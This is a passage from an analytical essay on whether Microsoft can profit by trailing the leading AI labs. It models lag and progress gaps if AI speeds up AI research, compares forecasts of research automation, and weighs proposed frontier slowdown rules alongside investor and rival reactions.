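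Microsoft's investments in the labs give its shareholders some further protection. The company recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in the spring quarter, and Ehsan values its stake in OpenAI at $135 billion. If the labs keep more of the profit, Microsoft gets part of it back through these investments, but they don't help a Copilot customer who wants the better model.

### AI that speeds up AI research

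Following works because methods spread faster than a leader can invent new ones. This could stop being true if a leading lab uses its best AI to develop the next one. The lab with the best model would then improve fastest, and followers would fall further behind.

Suppose Microsoft starts six months behind, and the leader's AI then doubles the speed of its research. The outcome depends on how much Microsoft speeds up. In the table, the lag is the time between the leader reaching a given level of progress and Microsoft reaching it. The gap is how much progress separates the two companies, measured in months of work at today's pace.

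| Microsoft's research speed (today = 1) | Lag after one year | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months of progress |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 12 months of progress |
| 1.2 | 7.8 months | 15.6 months of progress |
| 1 | 9 months | 18 months of progress |

In the second row, Microsoft's lag first falls to four months, because Microsoft is matching progress that the leader made at its old, slower pace. After a year the lag is back to exactly six months, but the gap has doubled. After a second year the lag reaches nine months. Nadella could therefore truthfully report a steady or shrinking lag while Microsoft was falling further behind the frontier.

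Two things could keep Microsoft's rate of progress closer to that of the leading labs. First, research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI labor can't replace. By Greenblatt's formula, a lab whose AI did ten times as much research work would progress only about 3.5 times as fast if its computing power stayed the same. Second, Microsoft can use the leaders' models in its own research, and would then speed up nearly as much as they do if it gets those models soon after the labs start using them.

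A lab that withholds a model for six months and uses it for internal research loses some sales but gains six months of faster progress, which makes withholding much more dangerous for a follower like Microsoft. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods helps, but that access ends early if OpenAI reaches AGI, so Microsoft could lose it just when it would be most useful.

Forecasters disagree about how soon this could happen. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up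 research at one lab.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day. They also expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They argue that how fast people and organizations change will determine how quickly AI affects society.

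Nadella said on the All-In podcast that models can already do far more than companies use them for, because companies take so long to change how they work. If that is right, trailing the leading labs should do Microsoft little harm, because its customers will take years to adopt what today's models can do and will need the training, security controls and integration that Microsoft sells.

Both forecasts could be right, because they are partly about different things. AI research might speed up sharply while office work changes slowly. Microsoft could then have several very good years as a distributor and still lose any realistic chance of building a frontier model, with little warning in its revenue.

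The AI Futures Project's dates deserve some caution. Previously, even the author with its earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029, so the forecast has moved by more than a year in one update and could move back. But the forecast matters even if Microsoft doubts it. Suleyman has said that Microsoft must be able to build state-of-the-art models within five years. That schedule is comfortable if Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, but even a one-in-three chance that the AI Futures Project is right would make it far too slow.

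### How a slowdown at the frontier would affect Microsoft

In the autumn of 2026, several leading labs called for slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The proposal includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

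A follower would gain time from such a wait. If Microsoft were six months behind and kept working at full speed while the leader stopped completely, one wait would cut its lag to between three and four months, and a second would cut it to two months or less. In practice it would gain less, because the leader's researchers could keep working with older models. The larger benefit would be that the leader couldn't immediately use its best AI to widen the gap.

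The effect on Microsoft would depend on what the law covered. If it restricted only the lab that built the stronger model, Microsoft might, absurdly, be able to use that model in its own research before its maker could. If it restricted anyone's use of the model, Microsoft would have to wait too. The rules might not apply to Microsoft's own models while they trailed, but once it caught up, it would face the same wait as the leaders.

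A slowdown would also make following more expensive. If methods improved only threefold a year instead of sixfold, a follower with a six-month lag would need 58 percent of the leader's computing power, up from 41 percent. Microsoft could catch up more easily, but it would lose some of the savings that Nadella's strategy depends on.

He was sympathetic to pausing when the All-In host asked him about it in September. He compared the labs' problems to a database fault that loses customers' data, which leaves an engineer no choice but to stop and repair it. He also supported independent testing. According to 凤凰网, he went further in his December essay, saying that a very capable model that isn't fully aligned could increase a company's internal security risks. That concern is reasonable, and it is also a good argument for buying an older model.

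### What investors and rivals have made of it

Investors had shown little excitement about Microsoft's models before Ignite. Microsoft's shares rose 1.08 percent on 15 October, the day it announced MAI-Base-2, then slipped slightly after hours. Ehsan thought investors were waiting for proof. He expected the model mainly to improve margins, because Microsoft keeps money it would otherwise pay a partner whenever its own model answers a query. But Microsoft's AI business was already bringing in more than $37 billion a year, so he doubted one model would change the company's earnings soon. The shares rose about 4 percent two weeks later, after Microsoft reported results in which the main news was Azure's growth.

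Most published reactions to Nadella's remarks at DealBook and his December essay came from technology journalists. Claessens stressed that Microsoft would keep control of access to the tools while offering cheaper models for particular jobs. Hunt found the argument convenient for Microsoft but thought Nadella was "onto something", and suggested that the best AI for many people may already exist. Neither assessed whether Microsoft's position can last, and a trailing model may be worth buying even if building it is a poor strategy.

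Rivals have challenged Microsoft's distribution rather than its models. The Next Web pointed out in July that Google Cloud was growing strongly, that Meta and SpaceX had begun selling computing power, and that customers who couldn't get enough capacity on Azure might not wait for it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% to $92.3 Billion as Azure Growth Hits 48%* (2026) reported on 1 December that Amazon's cloud division was developing AWS Quick, a product for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Amazon could be a more dangerous competitor to Copilot than a lab with a slightly better model. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, so Amazon could offer office workers much the same AI as Microsoft does, and Microsoft would have to rely on Word, Excel and Outlook to keep them.
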